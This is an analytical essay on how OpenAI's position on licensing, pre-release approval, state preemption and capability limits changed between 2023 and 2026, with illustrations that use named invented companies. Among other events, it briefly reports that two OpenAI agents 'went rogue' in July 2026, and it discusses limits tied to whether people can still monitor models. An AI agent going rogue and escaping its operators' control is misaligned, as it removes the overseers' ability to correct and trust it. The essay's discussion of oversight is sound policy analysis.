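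### What Altman called "disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened the hearing by attacking European regulation. When Cruz later asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI", Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

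Cruz asked about AI in general, while Altman's 2023 proposal would have required a licence only for models above a high threshold. Cruz also used the word "heavy-handed" in his question, which made it hard for Altman to give a different answer. The comparison with Europe was misleading too, because the EU AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

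Most of Altman's explanation had little to do with approval. He said the best models need computing power, algorithms and data, and that America could fall behind if it restricted training data or could not make chips. These points are not arguments against checking whether a model can help someone build a weapon. He came closer to the question only at the end, when he said he was "nervous about standards being set too early" and that the industry needed space to move quickly.

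Altman therefore did not explicitly reject his own plan in 2025, but he also did not repeat the careful distinction he had drawn for Senator Hirono in 2023 between models he wanted licensed and those he did not. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then said he did not think anyone on his side was proposing European-style pre-approval. Nobody in the room, including Altman, defended a licence for frontier models.

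Brad Smith of Microsoft, who had also supported licensing in 2023, agreed with Altman and warned that "pre-approval requirements" would slow innovation. But near the end of the hearing, he said that the federal government should be able to lead on "pre-release reviews". He may have meant reviews without the power to block a release, but he did not say so.

Cruz had asked Altman about approval by the government, so Lima-Strong's introduction to the transcript goes too far in saying that Altman rejected proposals for developers to "vet their systems" before release. When John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about voluntary independent evaluations, Altman called external testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process.

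Altman's remark about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also weak evidence that he had retreated from safety standards. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards. The other three witnesses said yes, but Altman, who had praised NIST's work on AI risk in 2023, said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Cantwell went on to compare the standards she had in mind to the technical protocols that let computers share web pages. Altman later told another senator that the industry should work out such protocols before a public body adopted them. That view is common among engineers and compatible with strict safety tests.

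### The reasons for the change

Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not, and that "some policy is good". He came closest at the hearing to explaining his change of mind when he said that, having "learned more about how the world works", he had grown more worried about policy going too far. He added that people want to trust a product as they trust an aeroplane, without testing it themselves. This was an odd comparison for an opponent of prior approval, because airlines cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. OpenAI had cited air travel in 2023 as a model for licensing.

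Altman did not tell Schatz what he had learned, but he gave a possible example to Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican. OpenAI's staff had a running joke about announcing a great new product that was "not available in the EU", because of the long process required there before a model's release. Altman expected Europeans to wait months for products that were quite safe. Such delays are a real drawback, and OpenAI had more experience of them in 2025 than in 2023. They are a good reason to keep a licence narrow and quick, but a weaker reason to have no licence at all, since some models may be dangerous enough to justify a wait.

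Competition with China is a less convincing explanation. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a strong open-weight model, showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. But when Cruz asked Altman how important DeepSeek was, Altman answered, "Not a huge deal." Altman had also warned the Senate in 2023 that an agency might let China overtake American companies, but he supported creating one anyway. He may have come to take the danger more seriously since then.

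Altman also did not claim that AI had turned out less dangerous than he had feared. In 2023 he had wanted licences to be required as AI approached artificial general intelligence, and in March 2025 Lehane wrote that America's AI industry was approaching it. By OpenAI's own account, then, the industry was nearing the point at which Altman had wanted licensing when the company stopped asking for it.

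Politics had also changed. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rule, and Cruz regarded even voluntary guidance as a threat to innovation. OpenAI wanted a great deal from this government, including faster permits, more electricity and the right to train on copyrighted material. "Infrastructure is destiny," Altman wrote in his prepared testimony, according to Fortune (2025). With so many requests, OpenAI had good reason not to press for an unpopular idea. This would explain silence about licensing better than opposition to it, though a leading question from the chairman may have been enough to turn silence into opposition.

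By 2025 OpenAI also had more to lose from a delay. Altman told the committee that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. In 2023 a licence would have applied only to more capable models that OpenAI had not yet built. By 2025 OpenAI was selling some of those models and preparing to sell others, so an approval process would have held up its own products. No document shows that this incentive changed Altman's mind. But it was predictable in 2023, and the critics who accused OpenAI of stalling had expected the company to lose interest once the rules might apply to it.

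### The push to override the states

In 2025, OpenAI sought preemption of state AI laws more clearly than any other federal policy. At the May hearing, Altman told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that complying with 50 sets of state rules would be "quite burdensome" and that he wanted one "light touch" federal framework. Cruz then asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation of AI, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that a single federal approach "sounds great to me". He therefore supported preemption in general but did not endorse a ten-year ban on state laws.

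House Republicans put such a ban into a budget bill within days. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws without giving the federal government any new power over frontier models. It went further than Lehane's March proposal, which would have exempted companies that cooperated with the government from state rules on frontier model security.

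In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can pressure states but cannot cancel their laws. Lehane had acknowledged this limit in a footnote in March, writing that preemption would require an act of Congress.

Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours national rules over state ones, began work in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI was not among the backers announced at the time. Brockman donated personally, so his donations are evidence of what one of the company's leaders wanted rather than of what the company did.

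The group and the company did not always take the same position. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. A month later OpenAI spoke in favour of the final, weaker version of the act. Critics can fairly point out that OpenAI could sound cooperative while its president paid for a campaign against the bill's sponsor. But this would be evidence of a company strategy only if OpenAI and the group had coordinated, and their public positions alone do not show that they did.

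### More testing, no veto

Altman went back to Washington in June 2026. OpenAI announced on 3 June that he would argue against requiring government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). He would also ask Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing. The department was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI wanted it to hire scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

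Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, describes this as a request for the government to have the capacity to evaluate models but not the authority to block them. She also understood Altman to be arguing that the government's review should stay voluntary. Semafor, however, reported that OpenAI's latest recommendations included "mandatory review of models". A mandatory review need not include a veto, so Semafor's report doesn't contradict Stanciuc's account of the authority to block models. If Semafor described the recommendations correctly, OpenAI was asking for mandatory testing, which is stricter than what Lehane had proposed in 2025 but weaker than a licence.

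| Date | Approval before release | Government testing | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2023 | Asked for "licensing or registration" and later for an agency that could withdraw a licence | Tests that a model must pass | No request for preemption |
| March 2025 | Not part of the proposed framework | "Purely voluntary", with rewards for taking part | Preemption of rules on frontier model security |
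| May 2025 | "Disastrous", in answer to a broad question | External testing is "critical" | One "light touch" federal framework |
| June 2026 | Opposed | More money and scientists, and reportedly a mandatory review | Matching state laws until Congress acts |

There is a good case for funding testers before requiring approval. In 2023 Altman could not give Senator Kennedy a list of tests with pass marks, and an agency without expert staff would either approve everything or hold up safe models. But a law could fund testers now and give them the power to block a release later, after the several years they need to build expertise. OpenAI argued against giving them that power at all.

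### The order that disclaimed licensing

Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement. Officials were alarmed because Anthropic had revealed in April that its model Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

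The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Altman had preferred a capability threshold of this kind in 2023. Because the test would be classified, a company would have to ask the government whether its model was covered.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created one by order without authority from an existing or new law, and expected the courts to stop any attempt without it. But one of the order's general provisions expressly preserved the powers agencies already had, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

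### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June the department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable. Export controls govern sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and American law can treat access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check every customer's nationality. According to DW, the government eased the restrictions at the start of July, so the models were off the market for nearly three weeks.

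OpenAI was then preparing to release GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had shown the model to officials and expected to stagger the launch, but did not expect to need the government's agreement for each customer. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to Altman on 24 June. He wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) put it. Altman told his staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder.

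On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Altman called the restriction "bad news" in a public post. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems against attack. OpenAI said it had agreed to the restriction because that was the fastest way to a wider release. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

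Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own restriction as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. This was probably true in a narrow legal sense, since the government had only made a request. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. OpenAI had already been cooperating with officials before that action, though, so fear can't be the whole explanation.

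Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, again called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* in October (Conner, 2026). Agencies had reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August, but the government had not published it. Like some of Trump's opponents, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had described the June order in much the same terms in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

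The label is mostly right. The government had delayed one model until it was satisfied and forced another company to withdraw two that were already in use, which are the main powers a licensing agency would have. But no official had claimed the power to decide who may train a model, and the government had used a separate tool for each company instead of one system. The government also had no published standards, deadline for decisions or clear way to appeal, which are most of what makes a licence tolerable to the people who need one.

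Conner calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order. The order's wording does not quite support this, because it stated only that one section did not create a licensing power, and it left the Commerce Department's other powers unchanged. Still, a developer who had relied on the word "voluntary" would have had good reason to feel deceived.

### Who gains when the government controls releases?

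In the short run, the restrictions hurt the two leading companies and did not apply to weaker competitors, roughly as one would expect from a licence with a high threshold. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese developers a victory. A customer who could not get Fable or GPT-5.6 in June could still download a Chinese open-weight model, although probably a less capable one.

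The delay to GPT-5.6 was too short to change the market much. A 12-day wait would cost Alder, the invented company that expected its new model to bring in $400 million a year, about $13 million in sales, which is less than its $20 million licence fee. The uncertainty may have been worse than the wait, since OpenAI could not know in June that the government would agree within two weeks.

When officials decide case by case, companies that know them have another advantage, which may matter more in the long run. Altman met White House officials about GPT-5.6 in early June and could speak to the Commerce Secretary two days before the launch. Larkfield, with sixty employees, would struggle to get either conversation. The 20 or so companies that the government approved as OpenAI's first customers also got a better model before their competitors did.

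Such a power may favour whichever leading company the government likes, rather than leading companies in general. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February over the use of the company's models, while OpenAI had signed a contract to provide AI for classified systems. Conner warns that a president could hold up one company's model and approve a competitor's. Favouritism may have played a part in June, but much of what happened also has an innocent explanation. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request to OpenAI as a sign that officials had not singled Anthropic out.

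None of this is regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the industry did not bring it about. OpenAI had lobbied against mandatory approval just over a week before the government acted against Anthropic, and it objected again when the government turned to OpenAI. If OpenAI still saw approval as a useful barrier to competitors, it had a good opportunity to support the government and did not take it. But a company might oppose this administration having such an unpredictable power and still want an independent agency to license it. OpenAI's conduct in June 2026 is therefore better evidence of its aims that summer than of its aims in 2023.

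A leading developer need not oppose approval on principle. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which called the system that Anthropic actually faced "arbitrary". OpenAI could have similarly asked Congress for a lawful approval process with clear standards and a right of appeal, but in June it asked for no approval process.

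Altman's tone changed again that summer. On 29 July, after two of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, he said on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). In early September the government was reviewing Astra, the first model OpenAI had placed in its own "critical" category for hacking ability. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman called the voluntary review a "productive process".

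## Do the limits OpenAI proposed in late 2026 revive the licensing idea?

OpenAI's new limits revive the principle behind licensing but don't include a licence. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs show they have adequate safeguards before building models beyond an agreed level of capability. They wanted the labs to agree on the limits, and they named no public body that could refuse permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan that month that was closer to what Altman had requested in 2023, and it drew the same accusation of regulatory capture.

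### From a slowdown to a limit

OpenAI's leaders began calling for restraint in earnest in September. On the 6th, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *An Alien Mind* for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In a passage quoted by Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in a summary of the essay also titled *An Alien Mind*, understood Pachocki to mean that OpenAI would hold back by itself if necessary, but that only broader coordination could enforce formal safety standards on everyone.

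Altman had meanwhile told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could catch up. Altman supported him and said the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He also backed independent auditors and shared standards, and said pacing did not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

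On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements, and shared rules for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. Altman made a similar appeal to the UN Security Council that month. These proposals would involve governments, but standards and incident reports do not amount to the approval before release that OpenAI had opposed in June.

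OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, was more specific about what should happen to a dangerous model. In it, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it should depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

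They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". That would be good evidence of sincerity if outsiders could measure how much the pause set the company back. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, had reported a pause as early as 18 August, so there may have been two. OpenAI still released its Astra model on 3 September, and by November it had an unreleased model more advanced than the latest version of Astra. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause in training might have freed chips for paying customers, which would have made it less of a sacrifice than it seemed.

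### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggested measuring progress towards the limits by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model is tested on a three-word text and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

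Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques only harness the intelligence this stage produces. On 22 November he published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

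The figures give a sense of how soon a limit might start to matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, estimates that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

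A limit on perplexity solves two problems that Altman left open in 2023. Unlike a compute threshold, it would not have to be lowered as algorithms improved, because perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. A developer can also measure perplexity during training and stop at the limit, before there is a finished model to test.

Compute thresholds can now miss frontier models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, some with far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. Biden's reporting rule would not have covered them if it had still been in force.

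### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

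The main problem with using loss is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In 2023 Altman wanted licences for models more capable than GPT-4, but a licensing rule based on perplexity alone would have let nearly three years of those models through.

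Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, as Lorica explains. A lab could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put its remaining effort into reinforcement learning. Labs could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, and might advance faster than before once they passed the limit.

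Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Models divide text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and different models divide it differently. Suppose a second model also gives the three-word text a probability of 1/64 but divides it into six tokens. Its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2, half the first model's score for an equally good prediction. Labs could avoid this by averaging over characters, but they would still need to use the same test text. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which competitors cannot see. If it shared the text so that competitors could test their models on it, they could also train on it.

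These objections count against using perplexity as the only measure, which OpenAI had not proposed. Kaplan acknowledged that Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements". Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic, which preferred capability tests, had not named a specific alternative. In 2023 Altman had also preferred a capability threshold but could not define one. The labs had at least made progress since then, because they were now debating a specific measure, although a flawed one.

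### Compared with the licence of 2023

| | Altman's proposal to the Senate, May 2023 | Altman and Brockman's proposal, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the line? | The government | The labs, by agreement, though society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed people |
| Who checks? | A new agency and independent auditors | Not specified |
| What is blocked? | Developing or releasing a model above the line without a licence | Going beyond a limit without showing adequate safeguards |
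| Who is exempt? | Developers of models no more capable than those of 2023 | Labs below the first limit, wherever that turns out to be |
| Can the state punish? | Yes, by withdrawing the licence | No penalty proposed |

The new plan is stricter in one respect, because it includes the possibility that some models should never be built. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. Licensing could also have stopped some models from being built, but in 2023 Altman presented it as a way for companies to develop AI safely.

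The 2026 plan has far weaker enforcement. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the worrying virus result, wanted to train a successor to Heron that would cross an agreed limit. The agency proposed in 2023 could have refused it a licence, but under the 2026 plan Larkfield could leave the agreement, or never join it, and train the model anyway.

The closest precedent is therefore the post on superintelligence that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published six days after Altman's testimony, rather than the testimony itself. They suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast capability grew each year, and warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. But in 2023 they also wanted an international authority with powers of inspection.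 Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had returned to the idea of an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

An agreement among labs is also hard to reconcile with a principle Altman (2026) set out in April. He wrote in *Our principles* that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI, and that these should be "not just made by AI labs". In November, Altman and Brockman still said that society should decide how far superintelligence may go, but they described no process for deciding. A voluntary agreement may have been the most that OpenAI could get quickly, since Congress had passed no law that the labs could have relied on, and in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". That doesn't explain why OpenAI did not also ask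 for a law to enforce the limits.

### Would a limit protect the leaders?

A ceiling on capability stops the leading company first. Suppose Alder, the large invented company, is 0.02 above the agreed limit on log-perplexity and its smaller competitor Birch is 0.10 above it. If both lower their log-perplexity by 0.156 a year, Alder reaches the limit in about a month and a half and Birch in just under eight months. If Alder then needs six months to prove its safeguards, Birch has almost caught up by the time Alder is allowed to continue.

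But Birch also has to prove that its safeguards are adequate. If that also takes six months, Alder regains its lead of about six months. If Birch needs a year because it has fewer safety staff, Alder's lead doubles to about a year. And if Alder publishes its methods and Birch can copy them in a month, the lead shrinks to little more than a month. So whether the plan would work as an entry barrier depends mainly on how hard it is to prove that safeguards are adequate and whether the leaders share what they learn. Altman and Brockman left the standard of proof open, as Altman had in 2023.

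If the test is whether people can monitor what a model does, open-weight developers would again have the most to fear, because they cannot monitor copies that others run. OpenAI might let them meet the test another way, such as by proving that the model is harmless even when unmonitored, but it has not said so.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's charge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for binding rules that would require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposed a general pause. The power to block training makes this plan among the strictest kinds of regulation, close to requiring a licence to develop a model.

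David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei had anticipated the charge in September, writing that Anthropic had argued for well-considered regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. Anthropic was therefore used to the accusation, but Amodei's remark does not answer it.

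Sacks had already made a narrower charge in July, that Anthropic wanted to restrict competition from open models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he was objecting to efforts to treat Chinese open-weight models as products of stolen intellectual property. He noted that two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Discouraging American developers from using such models would benefit Anthropic commercially by removing a cheap starting point for companies that compete with closed labs. But the stolen-property argument is separate from Amodei's November plan, and the benefit alone does not prove Anthropic's motive. It is also weak evidence about OpenAI, which had signed the July letter in support of open weights.

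Sacks's accusation is premature as a charge of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because Congress has not passed Amodei's plan and the administration that would have to enforce it has been hostile to it. The entry-barrier version of the accusation is more plausible, because Anthropic had a lot to protect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But unlike Sacks, who saw too much government, Karpf saw too little and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Sacks had said in September, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that safety was the developers' own job and that the fears were "becoming a panic".

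### Capture and collusion

If developers take Sacks's advice and deal with safety among themselves, they risk being accused of collusion instead of regulatory capture. On 18 September, days after Altman and Elon Musk had welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

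Competitors can collude without a regulator by agreeing to compete less, whereas capture requires the state to impose a rule that suits the industry. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back their products may break American antitrust law even if they mean well, but a line of Supreme Court decisions that began in 1961 generally protects them when they jointly lobby Congress to hold everyone back. The labs could therefore ask for a legal limit on capability with little antitrust risk, but might face a lawsuit if they adopted the same limit by private agreement.

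The subscribers have a plausible theory of harm, since a slowdown could leave them paying the same price for chatbots that improve more slowly. Proving an agreement is harder, because Altman, Amodei and Musk made their statements in public, and several companies may reach the same view after seeing the same dangers. Altman's remark to his staff about coordinating with competitors is more awkward for OpenAI, but it shows only that he wanted to coordinate, which doesn't prove an agreement. The proposal of 30 November, which came after the lawsuit, is an open call for the labs to agree. Kaplan described Pachocki's version more carefully, writing that labs could "individually" use the measure and "each" adopt common limits, which would be easier to defend in court.

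Before the lawsuit, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, the Associated Press reported, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Amodei's request suggests that he saw a legal risk, but companies planning a secret cartel would be unlikely to draw the government's attention to it. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. OpenAI argues that without shared rules a cautious lab falls behind a reckless one. Altman and Brockman also wrote on 30 November that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

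Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, was suspicious for another reason. He wrote in September that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists "to do the very opposite", Curi and colleagues reported. His criticism would apply to OpenAI's new proposal only if the company lobbied against a bill to enforce such limits, and no such bill exists yet.

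### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the name does not imply limits like those OpenAI proposed. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might check them.

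The accord belongs at the bottom of the ladder, beside voluntary testing, although private auditors rather than a government laboratory would check the companies. If Larkfield signed it, an auditor might find that its safety team had ignored the virus result, but Larkfield could still release Heron. Illinois's SB 315 is stricter because it requires a yearly audit by law. The accord includes a voluntary version of the independent audits that Altman proposed to Senator Kennedy in 2023. It also makes a start on the standards he proposed, but it does not create his third reform, an agency that could stop a model.

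Altman connected OpenAI's limits to the accord. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that the labs had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices, and that a discussion of perplexity could further those goals. If the standards due in January included a limit on capability, the administration would be overseeing something like OpenAI's plan. The limit would still be voluntary unless Congress gave an agency the power to enforce it.

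## Which explanation fits OpenAI's record best?

Until the end of 2025, OpenAI mostly behaved like a company that supported strict rules for the future while trying to soften rules that would soon apply to it. Sincere concern about future systems explains more of its conduct in 2026. The charge critics made most often in 2023, that OpenAI wanted licensing to keep competitors out, fits the record worst. No single explanation covers the whole record, and more than one can be true.

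### What each explanation predicts

If OpenAI wanted a licence to keep competitors out, we would expect it to have asked in 2023 for one that start-ups would need in order to catch up with GPT-4, and to have kept lobbying for it. In Europe, we would expect it to have favoured duties with a high fixed cost and opposed relief for small companies. We would also expect it to have backed SB 1047, or at least the parts that were hardest on open-weight developers. The 2025 reversal would be surprising, because a barrier becomes more valuable as competitors get closer. We would expect any limits it proposed in 2026 to have legal force and a standard of proof that only a rich company could meet.

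A company sincerely concerned about future systems would have asked in 2023 for strict rules on those systems and light ones on GPT-4. In Brussels, it would likewise have asked for lighter rules on GPT-3 and stricter ones on its successors. By outside estimates, SB 1047 applied only to models larger than GPT-4, so such a company would have supported the bill, tried to amend it, or proposed an equally strong federal rule. By 2025 it would have been pressing harder for licensing, because more capable models were arriving. In 2026 it would have proposed enforceable limits that burdened the company itself.

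If OpenAI supported rules for the distant future in order to soften or delay rules that would apply sooner, we would expect its 2023 proposal to be strict, vague and aimed at products it did not yet sell. We would also expect it to try to narrow European duties on existing models, and to oppose a binding state bill by pointing to Congress, then accept weaker bills once some kind of law looked likely. Finally, we would expect it to drop licensing at about the time a licence would have applied to its own models, and its 2026 limits to again lack a date and an enforcer.

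If OpenAI was adjusting its position to suit whoever held power in Washington, we would expect it to have welcomed regulation in May 2023, when senators of both parties wanted it, and to have turned against it after President Trump took office in January 2025. We would not expect it to have backed state laws while the White House was attacking them, or to have called for limits on AI that the administration disliked. This explanation implies little about how OpenAI would act in Brussels.

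If OpenAI changed its mind, it sincerely supported licensing in 2023 and began to oppose strict bills only later. People who change their minds can usually say why, and they keep the new view when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI should therefore have given its reasons in 2025, and it should not have returned to strict limits in 2026 unless something new had happened. The European white paper of 2022 came too early to test this explanation.

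### Fits and misfits

| Explanation | 2023 proposal | EU AI Act | State bills | 2025 reversal | 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping competitors out | Partly fits: a licence, but not for models equal to GPT-4 | Misfit: sought lighter rules, and later simpler ones for small firms | Mostly a misfit: opposed SB 1047 | Misfit | Unclear: no standard of proof |
| Sincere concern | Fits | Partly fits: light rules for GPT-3, but no known request for a licence for its successors | Misfit in 2024, better in 2026 | Misfit | Partly fits: a pause, but no enforcer |
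| Softening or delay | Mostly fits, though Altman also accepted audits of existing models | Fits | Fits until 2025, less well in 2026 | Fits | Mostly fits: no number, date or enforcer |
| Adjustment to Washington | Fits | No clear prediction | Misfit in 2026: backed state laws | Mostly fits, though OpenAI had gone quiet on licensing earlier | Mostly a misfit: officials had rejected a pause |
| Change of mind | Fits | No clear prediction | Partly fits, if the change came before August 2024 | Partly fits: Altman gave few reasons | Partly fits, if OpenAI changed its mind again |

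The softening or delay explanation fits the record best, but it also had the easiest test. Most companies prefer weaker rules to stronger ones, so a prediction that OpenAI would oppose strict bills and accept mild ones was always likely to come true. Still, the explanation would be much weaker if OpenAI had endorsed SB 1047 in 2024 or asked Congress in 2025 for a lawful approval process.

### The observations that separate them

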